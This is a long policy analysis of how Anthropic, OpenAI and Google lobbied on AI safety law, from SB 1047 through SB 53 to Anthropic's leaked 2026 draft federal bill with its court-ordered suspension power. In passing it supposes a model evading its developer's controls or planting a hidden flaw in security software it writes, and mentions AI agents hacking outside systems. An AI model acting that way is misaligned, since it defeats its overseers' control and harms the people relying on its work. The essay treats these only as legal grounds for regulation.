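In September an Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), suggested that the companies were motivated by political goals before the November midterm elections and by the money that they and their investors could make from planned stock market listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The report only summarises the evaluators' view, so it is hard to tell how much of that view rests on their experience of testing models.

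Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as military uses of AI that kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

The listings could matter in two ways. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and one that looks cautious may reassure nervous investors. But few investors would welcome a federal power to block the company's main product, so a company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to ask for one unless it was confident that the request would fail. With Trump in office, a company could reasonably expect that. The listings may well have affected the timing and tone of the 2026 statements, but they can't explain why Altman asked the Senate for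 a licensing agency in 2023.

The elections are a weaker explanation, because Amodei and Altman made some of their most demanding proposals on 30 November, after the vote. They could still have been courting the incoming Congress, but its members were the people most able to turn the proposals into law, so this would be odd if the two men wanted the proposals to fail.

Some observers take the warnings at face value, most emphatically the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Several employees have also left AI companies to raise the alarm, some giving up large sums.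 Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

This is strong evidence that the fear is real and that Amodei, at least, did not invent it to sell anything. The case for OpenAI's leaders is less clear. Alexander's own essay contains some evidence against one of them, Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's November memo on limiting superintelligence. It quotes a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 meeting in which Page Hedley, an OpenAI policy adviser, proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one person's recollection, and Brockman may have changed his mind in the nine years since.

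Sincerity doesn't settle the argument, because a sincere executive can still propose rules that happen to suit the company, as Karpf thinks Amodei has. VandeHei and Allen end their column with "Maybe we should believe them", but a legislator who believes the danger is real still has to decide whose draft to pass.

### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the proposals contain a real limit. Defenders can point to the blocking power in Anthropic's proposal and the capability thresholds in OpenAI's, while critics can point out that the proposals give no figure for acceptable risk. A bill that set one would weaken both objections, because officials would have less room to favour large companies and the companies would have given up something definite.

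The sides also disagree about whether the companies' lobbying matched their words. The two objections lead to different predictions about that lobbying. A company pursuing capture should push hard for mandatory rules, resist exemptions for small developers and want federal law to override stricter state laws. A company using its calls as a substitute should praise regulation in general but oppose or dilute particular bills. A company that meant what it said should support binding bills that other people wrote, including ones that would burden it. Anthropic and OpenAI may not belong in the same category, and Calvin's accusations concern only OpenAI.

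Another question is whether the companies have given anything up. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and VandeHei and Allen report that it recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Karpf counters that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the stock market listing. Mowshowitz, who shares Amodei's concern about the danger, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't. A pause is better evidence of restraint if the company had a choice about it, and any well-run business might stop for a few weeks after a serious security failure.

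## The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic showed a few congressional offices a draft bill that put its June framework into legal language. Politico obtained the confidential text and reported on it on 16 October. The bill would let a federal court suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum have published nothing as specific about when a government may stop a model. But the draft doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so a judge would have to infer a probability from the word "imminent".

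### An unfinished text

Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page discussion draft last edited on 29 September. The findings section is empty. The drafters offer a choice of titles, including the AEGIS Act, and leave penalties, some time limits and the budget in brackets or blank. The text does not mention Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

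The Commerce Department would be the regulator, and anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^25 operations would count as a frontier developer. Sacks's complaint that the bill would reach companies well behind the frontier has some basis, because this threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the June framework also required a company to meet a financial test before any obligation applied. But the draft has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, and Rijo describes the main duties, such as safety plans and outside evaluations, as falling on the biggest labs. A startup that exceeded the compute threshold would probably have lighter obligations.

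### From the evaluator to the judge

The process would start with independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and assess a lab and its frontier models every 180 days. Registering is much easier than getting a licence. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. In June Anthropic had suggested publishing standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects that without a licence requirement auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

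The draft bill lets a lab pay its own evaluator, provided that the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the lab can still hire a more lenient evaluator the next time, and an evaluation is due every 180 days. The rating agencies in Gomez's example had the same problem. Anthropic's June framework had a better solution, in which the government or a common industry fund would pay, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer.

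An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who noticed something alarming in the first week of a two-month review could therefore apparently wait until the end to report it. This is a strange gap in a rule about imminent danger, and a redraft could easily fix it.

To stop the model, Commerce would have to petition the federal district court in Washington and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. If Commerce won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal department, agency or office could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use, according to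 TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge would surely consider it anyway, since that danger is the reason for the case. But the developer's lawyers could cite a sentence in the statute about the costs of a suspension, and the government's lawyers would have no equivalent sentence to cite.

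The lack of deference seems to me the kind of clause that matters more in practice.

Courts usually give some weight to a regulator's technical findings. Here a judge with no training in biology or machine learning would have to choose between the government's experts and the developer's, and the developer knows its own model far better than anyone else.

Anthropic has good reason to want a court involved. The export-control order in the summer shut off two of its most advanced models after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and company executives, and a hearing before a judge would protect a company against that kind of decision. The dispute is about whether the hearing should come before or after the model is shut off. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compares the draft to the emergency procedures for workplace and chemical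 hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the model should be shut off before the hearing. He adds that even the workplace-safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without notice. Anthropic's June framework had included a similar option, emergency restrictions that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

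### Where the 50 deaths and $1 billion come from

The figures come from state law. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, referred to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same dollar figure but 100 people instead of 50. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the threshold in all the current US bills at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion. Mowshowitz calls these thresholds a compromise between people worried about AI risk, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher.

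SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework must cover harms of this size to comply. OpenAI's older safety policy sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, in the thousands of casualties, and neither threshold includes a probability.

Cimino says that Anthropic took the draft's threshold directly from California law. The numbers are the same, but SB 53 uses them to determine which dangers a company must plan for and disclose, whereas the draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene. Anthropic's June framework followed state law in defining a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", but the draft requires the risk to be imminent before a model can be blocked.

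Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the June framework, an imminent risk would similarly have justified emergency restrictions or a faster lawsuit. The draft, by contrast, lets the government block a model only if the risk is imminent.

### Two invented models

Suppose an evaluator concludes that one model has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of helping someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. Suppose also that another model is nearly certain to cause 40 deaths within a month by attacking hospital computers, with no other serious injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage.

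Commerce could not bring a case against the hospital model, even if the evaluator could name the hospitals, because forty deaths are fewer than the draft requires. TechSpot joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently "isn't really a problem". Any fixed threshold produces awkward cases just below it, but it is hard to defend a safety law under which the national regulator knows that a model is about to kill 40 people and cannot ask a judge to stop it. The victims' families could still sue. A state court might even be able to stop the model, because the draft restricts states only when they act on grounds of catastrophic risk, and 40 deaths would not count as a catastrophe.

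The pathogen model exceeds the severity threshold by a factor of 2,000. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, more than twice the hospital model's. Whether the Commerce Department could block it depends on how "imminent" is interpreted.

In ordinary usage, harm is imminent if it is likely to happen very soon. The chance of the pathogen attack during a 45-day suspension is about 1 in 8,000, which no judge would call likely, so the model would stay on the market. The same would be true the next year, because the chance in any 45-day period stays the same. Federal chemical law uses a roughly similar test, treating a risk as imminent if the injury is likely to happen before the regulator can finish a rule against it.

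Courts have sometimes read "imminent" more broadly. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western*, a 1996 case about contaminated land, the Supreme Court accepted that a threat can be imminent if it is present now, even if its effects come later. The pathogen model's abilities are present now, so Commerce might win on this reading. But a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of enabling the same attack would also have those abilities now. The judge would have to decide, without guidance from the statute, when the chance became too small to matter.

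Either way, one judge would decide, case by case, what probability of a catastrophe is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues wanted regulators to decide this in advance because it is a value judgement.

A numerical risk threshold could deal with both models. The Dutch nuclear rule, for example, would allow a yearly chance of about one in 1.6 million for an accident that killed 40 people and one in ten trillion for an accident that killed 100,000. Both models are far over those limits. An AI regulator might well choose much looser limits, but the judge would still have something to compare the evidence with. Nobody can reliably tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-100,000 risk, as Anthropic could object, but anyone who testifies that a harm is imminent is also estimating a probability, without writing it down. Anthropic could have left the threshold in brackets for legislators to settle, as the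 draft does with the penalties.

The same problem applies to the swarm of AI agents that Amodei warned of in September. He feared damage hundreds of times the draft's financial threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that a danger six months away is not yet imminent.

### Three causes instead of four risk areas

Under the draft, the risk must come from the creation or release of a biological weapon, from a cyberattack, or from a model evading its developer's controls. These correspond to three of the four risk areas in the June framework. According to CSIS, all other US bills also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had already left those out in June.

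"Evading its developer's controls" may also be narrower than the framework's "loss of control". If a developer lets a model write security software and the model plants a hidden flaw in it, the developer could argue that the model did not evade any controls, because it used only the access it was given. A court might disagree, but using the broader phrase would have avoided the argument.

The missing area, automated research, is not a ground for blocking a model under the draft, although in June Anthropic had listed a significant risk in any of the four areas as a possible ground. Hashim credits the draft with handling automated research elsewhere, along with failures of containment, and prefers the draft to its main rival in the House on these points. One argument for the omission is that faster research doesn't kill anyone directly and any deaths would come through one of the other three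 causes, but the imminence test weakens this argument. A model that speeds up the development of more dangerous models causes harm only several steps later, so the research that led to the harm is already complete by the time the harm is imminent.

The June framework also included procedural grounds for action, such as a missing or inadequate evaluation, whereas the draft let the government block a model only because of the risk it posed. A lab that skipped its evaluation might have to pay a penalty, but Commerce could not make compliance a condition of releasing its next model.

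Politico noted that none of the summer's reported incidents, in which AI agents hacked or probed outside systems, appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. TechCrunch described the risks in the draft as "a little bit far afield" from those incidents. That criticism is unfair about the causes of harm, since the draft lists cyberattacks and escapes from control, but it is stronger about the size of the harm. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that an attack like the one on Hugging Face showed that something far worse was about to happen.

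### What the states would lose

The draft would displace state laws on public disclosure of risks, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, including the main provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their laws on matters such as child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would preempt mostly the same state laws. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

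Calvin concludes that the draft probably makes it harder than it is today to get a court order restricting a frontier model. His argument is strong because the draft would prevent the states and every federal body except Commerce from acting, and Commerce would have to pass a difficult test. Cimino answers that the bill would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That is difficult to reconcile with the draft's ban on suspension by any other "department, agency, or officer", unless controlling who may receive a model does not count as suspending it.

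In June, Anthropic said that federal law should preempt state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The draft doesn't meet that condition because it omits licensing for evaluators and most of the grounds for blocking a model. It would also be hard to strengthen later. Commerce could not set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argues that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. This criticism is awkward for Anthropic because the company has had to revise its own definition of automated research twice in a year.

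### The backlash and Anthropic's defence

Most of the criticism came from people who usually support the policies Anthropic says it wants. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim read it as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as "on the defensive". Sacks attacked the same draft for covering too many companies, so the criticism came from both sides of the debate over regulation.

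An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had promoted since June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Cimino added that policymakers had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some measures Anthropic would like to become law, such as Amodei's ideas about pacing, because they were too new.

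The defence is partly right. The compute threshold, the outside evaluators, the severity bar and the option of going through a court all appear in the June framework or in the California law it cites. But the framework offered a range of options, and the bill left out the stronger ones on evaluators, grounds for blocking and emergency powers. It also made imminence a condition for blocking, which was not among the framework's options. The bill was therefore weaker than someone who had read only the framework would have expected.

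Cimino conceded some points within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said a new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz found the reply better than a full defence of the text but still unacceptable, because he thought Cimino was treating a basic fault as something adjustments could fix.

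In December, Amodei said he had not read the document, his team had exceeded its task by producing a complete text, and the preemption language was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. His account makes it less likely that the draft was his personal strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The congressional offices that received the draft had good reason to treat it as what Anthropic wanted.

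## What the companies did on state bills

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and all three laws let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power over safety plans, then gave the amended version lukewarm support.

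### What SB 1047 would have let California decide

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By March the bill proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would issue "guidance, standards, and best practices sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from models with hazardous capabilities, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Developers would have had to follow them. The Division would almost certainly have needed some view of which risks were reasonable, so it might have ended up defining an acceptable level of risk. But the bill did not require the Division to publish a probability, and the Division could have limited itself to technical matters such as testing methods.

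The March version also contained a demanding capability threshold. Before training a large model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would make it much easier to cause certain disasters, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million in damage. A developer that could not exclude this needed extra safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. If an unreasonable risk remained despite these safeguards, the developer could not start training.

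In June, legislators gave outside auditors a larger role. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before releasing a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) states that this was not a "state-sponsored licensing regime". That is correct, since no official would have approved individual models, but the requirement was closer to a licence than anything the three states have passed since.

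The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped both the Division and the certificate. A state agency, supervised by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, would have written binding rules on how much computation brought a model under the law and how auditors should work. The agency could have issued only guidance on preventing unreasonable risk, which developers would have had to "consider".

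The bill still banned developers from releasing a model or using it commercially if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the ban before anyone was harmed.

This had the form of a risk threshold, but "unreasonable" was its only indication of probability, and it gave no period or required level of confidence. A judge would have had to decide these. To help, the bill listed factors relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would have made it easier to catch a company that was more careless than its competitors, but harder to catch any of them if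 they were all careless.

Even so, SB 1047's ban was stronger than the blocking power in Anthropic's 2026 draft bill. To block the hypothetical model with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of helping someone kill 100,000 people, the government would have to show under the draft that the danger was imminent, which it probably isn't. SB 1047 would only have required California to show that the danger was unreasonable.

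### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support SB 1047 but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted them to eliminate the Frontier Model Division. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish safety plans, but the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in" them. If a deficient plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic called this a deterrence model.

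Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had failed to publish or follow a plan, if it had lied about the plan, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. Anthropic had therefore already lobbied for an imminence condition like the one that surprised readers of the 2026 draft. Even before Anthropic's lobbying, the bill limited some of the attorney general's remedies in a similar way.

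Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew what worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's scaling policy, yet the first product launch under the policy revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic said that state officials, who had never built a frontier model, might be wrong about how to prevent a catastrophe, and that a new agency might abuse a vague mandate.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a public limit on risk. Liability is also a poor substitute for a limit where the harm is largest, because a company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its value. Anthropic conceded in the same letter that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

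Legislators adopted many of the changes, including removing the Division. Anthropic was probably only partly responsible for that removal, because Wiener had told an audience of startup founders in July that he was open to it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). He was more reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred, and kept some of it.

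Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He assessed the bill's pros and cons but did not ask Newsom to sign it. Anthropic's two main remaining concerns were the state's power to write binding requirements for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. These powers were also the state's main means of checking compliance with the ban on unreasonable risk and enforcing it.

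Amodei expected this position to change. He wrote that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. Anthropic proposed its federal blocking power 22 months later. This is fairly strong support for his later claim that the company had always planned to ask for more as the evidence improved.

### OpenAI and Google against the bill

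OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047 on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, best handled by federal agencies with the relevant expertise. He objected to making California's attorney general and a state board responsible for them. He also argued that states would compete with the federal government for scarce specialists, and that differing state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

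Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is a slight exaggeration, because Kwon did criticise the enforcement provisions. But he objected to who would enforce the safety duties and did not argue that the duties were unreasonable.

Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency in 2023. OpenAI was consistent in wanting the federal government to act, but less so about what it wanted done. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. By his description, they would give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the backing of Congress, widen access to research computing, and pay for AI education. None of the measures he described would require a licence or give the government power to stop a dangerous release.

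Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best place for such rules, but he reached the opposite conclusion about California because he feared that Congress would not act in time. More than two years later, Congress still hadn't passed a frontier safety law.

Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. An Assembly committee listed Google as "opposing unless amended", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Google's warning was about the business climate and did not address who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Two years later, Demis Hassabis proposed a national body whose tests models would eventually have to pass, an idea similar to the certificate in the bill's June version.

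OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). Anthropic was therefore paying dues to a group fighting a bill that Anthropic had offered to support if it was amended. The Frontier Model Forum does not lobby, so its members' letters are the only evidence of their positions.

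Lovely quotes Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, who thought the real issue was "Who decides?" She said the people then making these decisions could "fit in a minivan".

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message to the state Senate on 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope and made little of its ban on unreasonable risk. He wrote that because the bill covered only models that used a great deal of computation and cost more than $100 million to train, it might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

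A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same basic weakness. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model has even fewer obligations than under SB 1047. If narrow scope had been his decisive objection to SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. He may have minded it less in a law that led the public to expect less. But the two bills differ more in what they require of the biggest companies. Newsom also opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he took seriously the warnings that they might leave.

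### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked academics and other experts for recommendations, and Wiener built SB 53 on their report. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company could choose a threshold that most Californians would consider reckless and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it.

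Earlier versions of SB 53 were stronger. The committee lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

- They dropped independent audits, which would have become compulsory in 2030.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
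- They let companies send summaries of the risks from internal use to a state office in confidence instead of publishing them.

In August 2026 Anthropic was on course to earn $65 billion a year, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of its revenue. SB 1047 would have set the maximum for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat at 10% of the cost of the computation used in training. For a full training run of any model the bill covered, that would have been at least $10 million.

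Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. The new bill included two of the smaller changes Anthropic had requested in July 2024. Companies would have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most safety incidents, and whistleblower protections would not cover contractors.

A year earlier, Amodei had told Newsom that transparency alone would not be enough. He said companies might "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval, so the law should add stronger incentives, such as greater liability. SB 53 has modest fines but no new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed the bill even though it lacked much of what the company had recently called an essential element, presumably because it preferred a weak law to none.

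Anthropic later defended SB 53 by saying it turned practices "responsible labs already voluntarily follow" into duties they could not quietly abandon. That benefit is real but limited. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so the law did not prevent the company from rewriting the policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. A company may also weaken its compliance document if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

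OpenAI's conduct is more disputed. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode sponsored SB 53, accused the company of using intimidation to undermine the bill while legislators were debating it. Goldman reports that he alleged OpenAI used its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode. Calvin has a stake in the dispute, since his organisation sponsored the bill and he says he was a target. As for Google, TechNet opposed SB 53 unless it was amended further, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

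### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. An early version would have required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers, and made developers hold back models that posed too high a risk. The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 has none of these provisions, and CSIS reports that the evaluations had met "fierce opposition". The final text also adopted SB 53's revenue test and its lower severity bar of 50 deaths. Developers choose their own thresholds in New York, as they do in California.

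Anthropic supported both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, while much of Silicon Valley fought them, according to WIRED. The clearest evidence of OpenAI's support dates from after both had become law. In a policy agenda published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) backed the two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as steps towards common standards, which a federal law would eventually replace.

SB 315, which Illinois approved in 2026, goes further than the California and New York bills by requiring third-party evaluation, which both of those states had dropped. The evaluators must report any failure to comply, and they can face penalties if they neglect their duties. CSIS worries that these penalties may discourage independent researchers from doing the work. OpenAI therefore endorsed a bill that imposes a real burden. But like the auditors in OpenAI's blueprint, the evaluators check compliance and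 do not decide how much risk is acceptable.

By July 2026 Anthropic was asking states to go further. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that disclosure rules and companies' self-reporting no longer provided enough protection against the most capable models. Anthropic still wanted only the federal government to have the power to block a model, though Fernandez called this an evolving conversation. In 2024 Amodei had supported state action partly because he expected Congress to be too slow. That argument applies at least as well to the power to block a dangerous model, because that power is of little use if it comes too late. Anthropic could answer that 50 separate state vetoes would be chaotic, but that is a better reason for having a single regulator than for having none until Congress acts.

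### Company pressure or missing evidence

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a transparency proposal that Anthropic published in 2025. It found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Wiener's office described SB 53 in similar terms, saying in a California State Senate press release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

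The finding is based on three laws and one prominent veto, and the laws influenced each other. CSIS suggests that once SB 53 passed in its final form, other states moved quickly towards it. Illinois is a partial exception because it kept compulsory evaluations. Still, no state has banned the release of models whose risk is too high, or required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped such bans because of industry opposition and a concern that they were too prescriptive.

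The best evidence that company pressure mattered is the order of events in California. SB 1047 passed the Senate 32 to 1. An earlier, stronger version of SB 53 passed the Assembly's privacy committee 10 to 0. Legislators then weakened SB 53, although they did not need to do so to win over that committee, and the committee attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise attributes the 2025 bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

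That pressure also came from outside the frontier developers, and others may have been its main source. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran what Lovely considers the most intense campaign against SB 1047, more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it, and Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress opposed it. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Anthropic's request to abolish the Frontier Model Division is the clearest case of a frontier developer asking a state to give up a body that might have set a limit, and legislators abolished it.

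The other explanation is that states had too little evidence to set a limit. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed SB 1047 because the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". The trade groups SIIA and CTA (2024) urged Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that standards for measuring the risks of frontier models did not exist. They had a motive to say so, but independent researchers largely agree with them. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to define acceptable risk but doubt that anyone can estimate risk reliably. As far as anyone knew in 2024, the models that SB 1047 was meant to cover did not exist yet.

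But California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation, which would have produced more evidence. This suggests that missing evidence was not the main obstacle. California kept incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risks, so it will get some evidence, though mostly from the companies themselves.

Legislators also chose other numbers without much science. Nobody had shown that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations, or that a catastrophe begins at 50 deaths rather than 100. A yearly probability would have been a similar choice, though harder to enforce because the state would need to estimate each model's risk. The lack of evidence explains why a state might hesitate to ban models based on a number, but not why it would decline to set a target for companies to aim at and auditors to report against.

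Pressure from companies can't explain the absence of a number either, because there was never one to remove. Three advocacy groups that don't sell AI models sponsored SB 1047, and even its strictest version relied on the word "unreasonable". American courts have long used reasonableness to judge cases ranging from careless driving to defective products, so it was a natural choice for people drafting a liability law. It also left a judge to decide how much risk is too much, probably after a company had already made its own decision.

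## What the companies did on federal law

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, so much of the debate in Washington has been about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress could replace state rules with stronger ones, weaker ones or nothing. If it chose nothing, states could not set limits on AI risk, and there would be no federal limits until Congress passed them. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked for preemption without proposing binding federal safety rules. Anthropic didn't ask for it, and its chief executive publicly opposed the version that came closest to passing.

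### What they told the White House in March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The companies' replies are good evidence of what they wanted, because each could choose its own requests instead of reacting to a bill.

OpenAI (2025) gave its first proposal the heading "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". It wanted the federal government to offer AI companies a partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Officials would learn about new capabilities and could test models on secure government premises. The companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than six months earlier, so it was presumably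 worried about a successor. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

Chris Lehane, who signed the submission, told reporters that part of the incentive for joining the federal process should be that companies "don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse, according to Insurance Journal (2025). But none of the six things OpenAI said the government would be able to do would have let it require anything of a developer or stop a release. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research group, told The Verge (2025) that the proposal "confuses me a little bit", and The Verge pointed out that OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the state laws.

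OpenAI gave two main reasons. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. The number of bills is a fair argument for a single national rule, although the count covers AI bills of every kind. The enforcement problem applies just as well to a federal law, so it is really an argument for light regulation.

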